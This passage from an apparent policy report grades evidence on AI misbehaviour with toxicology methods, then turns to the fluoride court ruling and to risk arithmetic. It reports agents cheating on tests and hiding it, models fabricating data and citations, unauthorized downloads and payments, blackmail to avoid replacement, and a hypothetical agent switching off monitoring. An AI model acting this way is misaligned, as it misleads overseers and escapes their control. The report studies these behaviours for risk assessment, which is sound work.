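| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
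| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences near the top are less reliable, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Agents with the same average can also behave very differently. An agent would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A Navigation Guide reviewer would also want to know that Gray Swan, which pays for these public tests itself, sells private ones to AI developers.

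Other teams have found cheating on different tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of the models didn't admit it when asked.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions, running each combination once, and had all 1,518 runs audited. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some instructions seemed to make four of the models cheat more, but that could be chance,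 because each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Preregistration made the plan public before the results were known. Agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of earlier submissions. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

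Seeing another agent cheat successfully made cheating far more common. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a cheat succeed and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it.

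The test evidence is **sufficient** because this design is close to a randomized trial and its results agree with those of Kouremetis on the main point, that agents cheat more when cheating seems likely to work.

#### What counts as cheating

Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on who looks for it and how they define it. Kouremetis cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study, both far below 37.1%. The agents in those audits may really have cheated less, but the audits may also have missed a lot of cheating.

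In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, and proposes building known shortcuts into each task so that a program can record when an agent takes one. This makes detection more reliable, but the program can't catch shortcuts that nobody planted.

An AI judge can also give the right score for the wrong reasons. In Petrova and Burden's study, an AI judge's scores correlated strongly with people's (r = 0.84), but the judge and the people often disagreed about which faults a model had shown.

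Even a correct log can leave it unclear whether the behaviour it records has been labelled correctly. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra was asked to show its own ability at chess while a chess program was available in its workspace. The model used the program in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In five further attempts, the model lost without ever using the program.

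If the definition had made no difference, the chance of all five honest attempts falling in the second group would be 1 in 53,130. Some of what looked like cheating was therefore probably a reasonable reading of vague instructions, though that doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the program. OHAT would treat an unclear outcome like this as a risk of bias. The problem is smaller for Kouremetis, because some of the models cheated even when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

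#### Incidents outside planned experiments

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its models did something unauthorized or unwanted. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the earliest was in January and the latest on 6 October, and most happened in May or June, though OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

Only some of these incidents are cheating in the sense used here. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes two clear examples from the first batch of incidents disclosed under OpenAI's new reporting framework. One model couldn't find the earnings figures it needed, so it invented them. Another solved a problem by itself but had to cite a web page, so it created a file and cited that.

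In the more alarming incidents, models exceeded their authority to complete a task. One downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and another made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. This is a separate hazard from cheating and needs its own question. The hospital case is still relevant to how cheating develops, because an automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct and so may have rewarded the behaviour.

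OpenAI's reports describe real events, some of which affected outsiders, and they are valuable because they show that cheating also occurs when nobody has set a trap for it. But the first six incidents arose during training or evaluation, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, and not while customers were using a product, so they aren't deployment evidence. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of incidents partly reflects what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish.

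User complaints are closer to real use but much less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, mainly from software developers' forums. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, and a report can have more than one label. Nobody has verified the reports, and some may describe ordinary software faults or badly worded requests.

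The deployment evidence barely qualifies as **limited**. So many separate complaints are hard to dismiss entirely, particularly since they describe the behaviour that researchers see in tests. A stricter panel might grade the evidence inadequate until somebody had checked the logs behind at least a few of the complaints.

#### How training can teach a model to please its grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, observing the model's behaviour won't show which it has learned.

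Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The main honesty experiment had four steps:

1. Write a large set of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. Write a second set in which the preferences are reversed.
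2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies have opposite beliefs.
3. Give both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and can finish only by breaking the promise.
4. Compare how often each copy breaks it.

The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred and contained no descriptions of AI behaviour for the model to imitate. Each figure below comes from about 300 runs.

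| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. In a second test, on falsifying reports, the difference was also small early in training and large later.

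The documents must give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences to rule out an innocent explanation. If they described only the grader's wishes, a model might follow them because it assumed that users or developers wanted the same thing. This happened in preliminary experiments.

They also checked the method on three model organisms, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. It failed in some tests of the model trained to please users, perhaps because that training had not worked very well.

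Tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, gave similar but less consistent results. On average across 14 coding tests, the late version was more likely than the early one to follow the grader, while behaviour in conflicts between other parties changed little. But the increase was clear in only two of the four main tests and uncertain in the others, and the researchers didn't know why.

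Two more findings link pleasing the grader to cheating. Other researchers had trained the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to reward hack. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

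This is good evidence about a cause, and the Claude result comes from a model in the same family as a released one. I would still rate the mechanistic evidence **limited**, because the o3 results varied between tests for no known reason and came from versions that OpenAI never released. The 87% figure is also mechanistic evidence. It helps explain cheating, but it can't be used as a rate for the version of o3 that people used.

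Cheating by AI agents is therefore a **probable hazard**, based on sufficient test evidence and limited deployment evidence. If a panel rejected the user reports, the grade would fall to "possible". It would rise to "known" if researchers using different methods traced cheating to the same cause in several released models, or if investigators confirmed cheating from the logs of two unrelated companies.

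The grade covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Gray Swan saw Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat almost 80 times as often. A panel could exempt a model only if there were strong evidence that it didn't cheat, and one low average is far from strong evidence.

### Emergent misalignment

The question about emergent misalignment is whether training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated matters more often than training it on similar but harmless examples. The people exposed are the users of a model that a company has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) on flawed data.

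In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and arguments that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same set.

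The most informative control used the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on the examples showing an assistant behaving badly towards its user.

The 20% rate was measured on questions the researchers had selected, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in general. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also became misaligned but misbehaved much less often.

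Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned. The effect appeared in three families of models, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't depend on some oddity of GPT-4o or insecure code.

All these researchers deliberately chose bad training data, and a critic might object that no sensible company would do that. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a more realistic route in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, including sabotaging code for a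 safety project in 12% of runs. Faisal reports that Anthropic published similar results in August 2026. If cheating in training leads to wider misbehaviour, the hazards in this section are partly connected.

#### What happens inside the models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad data. Several patterns had become stronger, including one they associated with toxic characters in the model's original training text. Artificially strengthening that pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model.

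Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied a smaller open model and found a direction in its internal activity that distinguished misaligned answers from ordinary ones. Removing this direction greatly reduced misbehaviour, even in versions of the model that the team had trained on different data or with more adjustable parameters. IARC gives extra weight to this kind of suppression experiment.

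Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how narrow training changed a model's activity on the training examples and on unrelated questions. The changes overlapped moderately or highly, as expected if the training had altered something general. They also tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less broad misbehaviour, but found no strong example. The model's activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly, which may explain why the misbehaviour is so uneven.

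The mechanistic evidence is **strong** because different methods mostly agree on what produces the behaviour, and the rating depends only on that agreement. Researchers still don't fully understand why training strengthens a general tendency when a narrow one would also fit the examples.

The test evidence is only **limited**, because every model in these studies is a model organism. It still counts because the broad misbehaviour was a side effect that flawed data in ordinary training could also cause. The deployment evidence is **inadequate**, because none of these studies traces a commercial product's behaviour to a narrow fault in its training data. Emergent misalignment is therefore a **possible hazard**.

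The rule about model organisms is probably too strict for this claim. Here the training is the exposure under study, so a model without it could serve only as a control. A panel that accepted this argument would rate the test evidence sufficient, because several teams have found the effect with different data and suitable controls. The grade would then be "probable", since some of the mechanistic evidence comes from GPT-4o, a released model.

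A real case would have the same result under the current rules. Suppose a company fine-tuned a customer-service model on careless refund advice, and the model began giving customers dangerous health advice. If the company published its data and logs, the deployment evidence would count as at least limited, and emergent misalignment would become a probable hazard.

### The grades, and what happens if contrived scenarios count for less

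| Claim | Deployment evidence | Test evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models blackmail people when faced with replacement | Inadequate | Limited | Inadequate | Not classifiable |
| AI agents cheat on their tasks | Limited | Sufficient | Limited | Probable hazard |
| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | Inadequate | Limited | Strong | Possible hazard |

In these ratings, the pressure in a test counts as a high dose and doesn't lower a study's rating. Some reviewers would instead regard every contrived scenario as indirect evidence and lower the test rating by one level.

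For cheating, the test evidence would fall from sufficient to limited. Of the three findings, only the limited deployment evidence would still count towards the grade, so cheating would drop from a probable to a **possible hazard**. The other two grades would stay the same, because blackmail is already not classifiable and the grade for emergent misalignment depends on its mechanistic evidence.

Lowering the rating for every scenario seems too harsh, because some of the cheating tests resemble ordinary work. Clearing space on a shared system is a common task, and many software teams do what Vaid's agents were told to expect, which is to accept code once it passes automatic tests. The puzzles Kouremetis used are easier to question, since an agent could look up published solutions, which it can't do for most new work.

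Even if a panel discounted only those puzzles, the rating would again fall to limited, because Vaid's experiments would be the only remaining test evidence with the right comparison. A second team could restore the higher rating by comparing how often agents cheat on realistic office or programming tasks when they expect the cheat to work and when they don't.

Reviewers could also measure how realistic a scenario is instead of arguing about it. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 100 of their scenarios. The average score for plausibility in real use was 3.86 out of 5, lowered in part by deliberate attacks that ordinary users would rarely attempt. A panel could require a minimum score before giving a scenario full weight. It should set that minimum in its protocol, before anyone knows which grades it would change.

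## Estimating the risk once a hazard has been graded

To estimate how many of its AI agents will cheat next month, a company needs to know how often the agents meet the conditions that lead to cheating, and how often they cheat under those conditions. A grade of "probable hazard" includes neither rate. The dispute over fluoride in American drinking water shows how to estimate both for a chemical, because a federal judge had to work through every step in public.

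### How a court went from hazard to risk

Many American water utilities add fluoride to tap water to protect teeth. The recommended level is 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L). In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program published a monograph on fluoride and children's intelligence, using OHAT's method. Its reviewers concluded, with moderate confidence, that exposure above 1.5 mg/L is associated with lower IQ in children. They rated 19 of the 72 IQ studies high-quality, and 18 of those found the association.

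Most Americans wanted to know about 0.7 mg/L, which is less than half of 1.5 mg/L. The reviewers said only that lower exposures needed more study. They did not set a level of concern, which OHAT does by comparing a hazard with people's actual exposure.

A court instead judged the risk of fluoridating water at 0.7 mg/L. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets citizens petition the EPA to regulate a chemical that poses an "unreasonable risk", and sue if the agency refuses. The campaign group Food & Water Watch and others petitioned in 2016, and the EPA refused. In September 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at this level poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children. According to E&E News' *Fluoride ruling pushes EPA for regulatory action*, this was the first time a judge had decided such a question after the EPA rejected a petition.

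The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024) follows the EPA's own procedure:

1. Choose an effect level, the exposure at which harm starts to appear.
2. Measure how much exposure people actually have.
3. Divide the effect level by the exposure. The result is the margin of exposure.
4. Compare it with the margin that safety requires. If the actual margin is smaller, there is a risk.
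5. Decide whether the risk is unreasonable, given the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and the strength of the evidence. The law excludes costs from this decision.

The required margin comes from multiplying safety factors. The EPA normally uses a factor of 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. It generally adds another factor of 10 if the effect level is the lowest one at which studies saw harm, since harm may begin lower. (The acceptable daily intake of aspartame also includes a safety factor of 100.)

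Chen did the calculation with several effect levels. The main results were:

| Effect level | Actual exposure | Actual margin | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L (median) | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.28 mg/L in urine | 1.89 mg/L (95th percentile) | 0.15 | 10 |
| 1.536 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L (median) | 1.9 | 10 |
| 4 mg/L in water | 0.7 mg/L | 5.7 | 100 |

The urine figures are for pregnant women. The effect level of 0.28 mg/L comes from a 2023 analysis of mothers and children in Mexico, Canada and Denmark. The researchers estimated the concentration of fluoride in a mother's urine that was associated with a one-point drop in her child's IQ. Their best estimate was 0.45 mg/L, with a lower confidence limit of 0.28 mg/L, which the EPA's methods allow as an effect level.

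The other two levels were concessions to the EPA. The agency argued that a curve might fit the data better than the straight line behind the 0.28 figure. An earlier analysis with a curve had given 0.768 mg/L but left out the Danish families, so Chen doubled it to allow for the omission. He also tried 4 mg/L in drinking water, where even the EPA's expert agreed that there was more evidence of harm. Dividing that by a single safety factor of 10 would still make 0.4 mg/L the highest safe level, which is below the 0.7 mg/L in American water.

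### The objections to the fluoride ruling

The EPA's main objection was that the evidence below 1.5 mg/L was unclear. At those levels, a Mexican study found lower IQ in children whose mothers had more fluoride in their urine, and a Canadian study found this association only in boys. The Danish study found no significant association. A Spanish study found that boys' scores were 15 points higher for each extra mg/L in their mothers' urine, a result that the EPA's own expert doubted.

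Chen replied that the law doesn't require proof of harm at 0.7 mg/L, only that the margin be too small. He also accepted testimony that an effect is hard to detect when everyone in a study has similar exposure. That is true, and it's a good reason not to treat the Danish result as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists at those levels.

The EPA also objected to measuring fluoride in urine, because some of it comes from tea, toothpaste and other sources. Chen inferred that water accounts for about half, citing a Canadian study in which pregnant women in fluoridated areas had about twice as much fluoride in their urine as those elsewhere. Halving the median exposure raises the first margin in the table from 0.35 to 0.7, which is still far below 10. He also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs needed a computer model to estimate from urine levels how much fluoride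 people swallowed, since the EPA had used such models in only five of its first ten evaluations under the amended law.

The ruling is weaker where it estimates the size of the harm. It divides the two exposure levels by 0.28 to get losses of about 2.9 IQ points at the median and 6.75 at the 95th percentile. But 0.28 is the cautious end of a confidence interval, which is appropriate for setting a safety margin but overstates the likely loss. Using the best estimate of 0.45, and counting only the half of the fluoride that comes from water, gives losses of about 0.9 and 2.1 points. These estimates also assume that fluoride causes the whole difference in IQ and that the relationship is linear.

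A margin of exposure can show that people are too close to a harmful level, but unlike an estimate of expected harm, it doesn't show how many of them will be harmed or how badly. Chen acknowledged that the finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health".

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the ruling on 21 May 2026, in an opinion attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Chen had paused the case after a first trial in 2020 to wait for the monograph, and later held a second trial although both sides had asked him to decide on the evidence from the first. The appeal judges ruled that he had taken over the case from the parties. They told the district court to decide again using only the record of the first trial, which predates the final monograph and the published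 analysis behind the 0.28 figure.

The appeal judges did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L poses an unreasonable risk (Beveridge & Diamond, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*). Nobody had asked them to review the science, because the EPA appealed only on legal grounds (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to extend their deadline for filing a petition to 19 October.

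### Exposure for an AI agent

Suppose tests have shown that an AI agent sometimes switches off a company's monitoring software when the software interferes with the agent's task. Exposure then depends on how often agents in real use meet such a conflict, what they have permission to do when it happens, and which safeguards could stop them.

An agent's permissions can matter more than how often it meets a conflict. An agent that can only read files can't switch anything off even if it meets conflicts constantly, while one that administers a hospital's servers could do serious damage the first time.

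*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for AI developers that use their own newest models internally, and it includes a useful list of what to record. It sorts evidence about AI misbehaviour into means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity is close to what toxicologists call exposure, and includes the model's uses, permissions and monitoring, as well as tests of whether the safeguards work. Internal models are a demanding case because they may have access to training systems, security controls and the weights of other models.

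A company can measure how often conflicts occur by drawing a random sample of its agents' logs and having two people check each one for a conflict. If they find 10 conflicts in 10,000 logs, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. This is probably more useful for estimating the risk than designing a blackmail scenario.

### Measuring a dose-response relationship

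The tests should vary one kind of pressure that also appears in the logs. For this agent, it could be the number of hours by which the monitoring software delays the task. Researchers would then:

1. Write one realistic task and fix the model version, instructions, tools and permissions.
2. Run it with no delay, and with delays of, say, one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours.
3. Record how often the agent switches off the monitoring at each level.
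4. Repeat the series with a different task.

The levels should include the delays that agents ordinarily meet. Published demonstrations often test only extreme delays, because models misbehave frequently enough to study at those levels. A misbehavior rate of 15% at a hundred hours is compatible with a rate of 5% at one hour, or with zero. If the rate jumps somewhere between two distant levels, a straight line through them would be badly wrong.

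Ruling out a low rate of harmful behavior takes many runs. Three hundred runs without the behavior can't rule out a rate of 1%, and researchers would need about 30,000 to rule out 0.01%. An experiment on 30,000 mice would be enormous, but a developer can feasibly run an agent that many times.

The safety factor of 10 has no basis when applied to AI models. Toxicologists chose it to cover differences between people, and nobody has measured how much AI models differ in their response to a delay. If sabotage first became more common at a delay of 20 hours, a panel using the factor would call anything above two hours too close. Estimating how many events to expect at least makes the panel's assumptions explicit.

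### Calculating the expected number of events

The basic formula is:

**expected harmful events = uses × share of uses with the trigger × rate given the trigger × share not caught**

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year. One task in 1,000 involves a conflict serious enough to make the agent miss a deadline. In that situation the agent tries to switch off the monitoring 1% of the time, and the company's safeguards fail to catch 10% of those attempts.

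- **Tasks with the trigger:** 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000
- **Attempts to switch off the monitoring:** 10,000 × 1% = 100
- **Attempts not caught:** 100 × 10% = 10

The company should expect about 10 successful attempts a year. To assess the full risk, it would also have to estimate the damage from each one, which depends mostly on the agent's permissions.

Real conflicts come in different strengths, so a better calculation does the same for each level and adds the results. These inputs are invented too:

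| Conflict | Share of tasks | Rate of sabotage | Attempts a year | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small delay | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 1 |
| Missed deadline | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| Failed project | 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 15 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | | **125** | **12.5** |

Failed projects are so rare in this example that they produce only 12% of the attempts, though a published demonstration would probably feature one because 15% is a striking number. Small delays are the bigger concern, because researchers could easily misjudge how often they lead to sabotage. If researchers had run only 300 tests and seen no sabotage, the true rate could be 1% instead of 0.01%. Small delays would then lead to 1,000 attempts a year, far more than the other two levels together.

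Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the agents work under safeguards that catch 99% of sabotage attempts and the other half have no safeguards. If the agents can tell the difference, they might attempt sabotage in 0.1% of conflicts in the first group and 1.9% in the second. The average attempt rate is 1% and the average share not caught is 50.5%, so the formula gives a successful sabotage rate of 0.5% of conflicts. The true rate is 0.95%, because the agents misbehave mostly where nobody will catch them. The company should calculate the risk for each group separately.

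### How one bad estimate spoils the result

Suppose the company hasn't sampled its logs and can say only that a missed deadline occurs in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 tasks. If the other inputs stay the same, the expected number of successful attempts is between 0.1 and 100 a year. This estimate has the same thousandfold uncertainty as the missed-deadline rate, and more precise values for the other inputs can't reduce it.

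Uncertainty in a second factor widens the overall range by less than multiplying the two ranges would suggest. If the rate of sabotage is also uncertain, over a tenfold range, multiplying that by the thousandfold range gives 10,000-fold, but this worst case requires both errors to be extreme in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. A thousandfold range is three powers of ten wide and a tenfold range is one, so the combined width is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 powers of ten, or about 1,450-fold.

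This arithmetic can help researchers decide what to study next. If they measured the rate of sabotage perfectly, the range would shrink only from 1,450-fold to 1,000-fold. If they sampled enough logs to reduce the uncertainty about how often the trigger occurs from a thousandfold to tenfold, the range would shrink to about 26-fold. AI safety researchers have put much more effort into measuring rates in contrived scenarios than into finding out how often the conditions in those scenarios arise. For many hazards, the frequency of those conditions is probably the more uncertain of the two.

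### What anyone has measured so far

The most useful figures come from developers that monitor their own traffic, because they know how many conversations they checked. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3, on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. These figures are old, they come from the company that sells the models, and "deception" covers everything from trivial false claims to serious ones. They can't be used as rates for blackmail or sabotage.

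Incident counts are much harder to turn into rates, because nobody knows how many uses OpenAI's 19 disclosed incidents or the 217 public complaints of reward hacking came from. Nobody knows what share of incidents people report, either. If they report 1 in 10, the 217 complaints represent about 2,200 cases, and if they report 1 in 10,000, the complaints represent about 2 million, which is another thousandfold range.

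In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to forecast rare behaviour before it happens. Some requests are much more likely than others to draw out a harmful answer, so they estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a test set, including requests where it is tiny. Then they look at how the highest probabilities rise as the set grows, and extend the pattern to the number of requests a deployed model would receive. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

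This could greatly reduce testing, but only if the test requests resemble real ones and the model doesn't behave differently because it recognizes a test. Extending a curve beyond the data is as risky here as it was in the mouse studies.

Chin (2025) maps the route from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin doesn't assign probabilities to the pathways, but mapping them is a sensible first step because it identifies which probabilities someone would need to estimate.

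*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, with estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The models multiply these quantities, as in the sabotage example. Many of the inputs are judgements by human experts, or by language models playing experts, about what a benchmark score implies for a real attack. The models are valuable because they make those judgements visible, but they don't replace measurement.

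Developers' risk reports mostly state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called that risk "very low but not negligible". A reader can't tell whether that means one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

Delaney and colleagues explain that California and New York require large developers to report on risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so more reports are coming. But both laws leave developers a lot of discretion over what the reports contain. Their guide recommends publishing records of observed misbehaviour along with permissions and safeguards. If developers also stated how many tasks those records cover, outsiders could start to calculate rates of misbehaviour.

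Even a good estimate of an AI risk could be compared with few clear limits on what is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The EPA, by contrast, could tell the court that it normally wants a margin of 10.

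### Why past exposure may be a poor guide

A long record without harm is weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than for a chemical such as fluoride, because the agent's next version may be able to do things the last one couldn't. For example, an agent that has never disabled a monitoring system may have been unable to.

Exposure also changes, partly in response to a good record. A company whose agents have caused no trouble for a year will probably give them more permissions and check their work less. But that year passed under the old permissions and checks, so it can't show what will happen under the new ones.

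Stelling and colleagues give more reasons why AI developers may be unable to learn from accidents as airlines did. Some harms could be irreversible or worldwide. A model might hide a dangerous ability during tests, or find ways around restrictions, and competition may push companies to release models before safeguards are ready. Developers also tend to first use new models for real tasks out of public view. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues.

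People who favour acting on the hazard alone argue that safeguards should depend on what a model can do, without waiting for an estimate of how often it will do it. By the time anyone has measured that rate, the model may be obsolete or the damage done. The argument is persuasive for irreversible harms, such as the release of a pathogen, because even one event is too many and there would be no earlier events to warn of it.

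The argument for a rule based only on hazard is much less persuasive for a hazard such as cheating on tasks. Companies can usually detect some of the cheating, repair the damage and learn from it, so its rate can be measured and is useful to know. Such a rule would also be hard to apply. Chin treats abilities as hazards but notes that the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapon. Almost every capable model is a hazard in this sense, so the rule would have to restrict nearly all of them or set a threshold, and the obvious thresholds involve exposure.

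### Hazard-based and risk-based rules

Chemical regulators have used both hazard-based and risk-based rules for decades. EU pesticide law is the best-known hazard-based example. If the EU classifies an active ingredient as a known or presumed human carcinogen, regulators normally can't approve it, even if the expected number of cancers is tiny. They can make an exception if human exposure is negligible, for instance because the product is used only in closed systems. The US Toxic Substances Control Act is risk-based. It requires the EPA to regulate a chemical only if the chemical poses an unreasonable risk as people actually use it.

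The main difference is that under the EU rule a manufacturer loses its market while exposure remains uncertain, whereas under the American law people remain exposed while the agency and the courts work out the risk. For fluoride, that has taken ten years so far, and the case has gone back to a trial record from 2020.

Hazard-based rules are quicker to apply, and a company can't avoid them by estimating exposure optimistically. But they can remove a useful product that would have harmed almost nobody, and farmers may replace it with something less thoroughly studied. They also give people more reason to dispute the classification, as happened with glyphosate.

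AI rules already mix hazard-based and risk-based approaches. A capability threshold in a developer's safety policy is hazard-based, because it takes effect when a model can do something dangerous. The Californian and New York laws require developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk but set no minimum standard, so a developer could comply with a risk estimate that nobody outside the company can check.

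Ten years is far too long for AI, and a purely risk-based system would often produce its estimate after the model had been retired. It would make more sense to take the least burdensome measures as soon as a hazard is graded, such as keeping logs, checking samples of them for the trigger and limiting permissions. Regulators could then use the risk estimate, once it is ready, to decide on more burdensome measures, such as withdrawing a product.

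For irreversible harms, a "probable" grade should be enough to require strong safeguards, without waiting for an estimate of how often the harm occurs. The EU's exception for negligible exposure would adapt easily to AI. A developer could still study a model with this grade on a computer with no network connection, as a factory can use a dangerous chemical in a sealed system.

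## Reporting an AI finding so that it is not read as a risk estimate

Most people who act on an AI finding have read a headline or a summary, not the study itself. A sentence about a finding can state what a model is able to do, how often it did so in a test, or how often it does so in real use. Readers who mistake a test rate for a rate in real use are treating a demonstration as a forecast. Coverage of two findings suggests that writers seldom claim to know the rate in real use, but often leave out the conditions that would stop readers from assuming one.

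### The blackmail result, from study to citation

Claude's blackmail first made the news in May 2025, when Anthropic described one test in the safety document for Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. In June, Lynch and colleagues published Anthropic's larger study, *Agentic misalignment*, and the coverage included PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*.

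Within days, on 25 June, Representative Neal Dunn asked about the subject at a House hearing on competition with China, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Anthropic's Jack Clark was a witness, and Anthropic (2025) later answered further questions in writing. The rates were still circulating long afterwards, for example in Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* and in The Jerusalem Post.

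| Source | Passage | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed the user 96% of the time" | Frequency in the test |
| Anthropic | The probability of real harm is "currently still very low" | Frequency in use, without a figure |
| Nolan, headline | The model "threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down" | Capability, with no mention of a test |
| PYMNTS, headline | AI agents "can misbehave if cornered" | Capability, with a condition |
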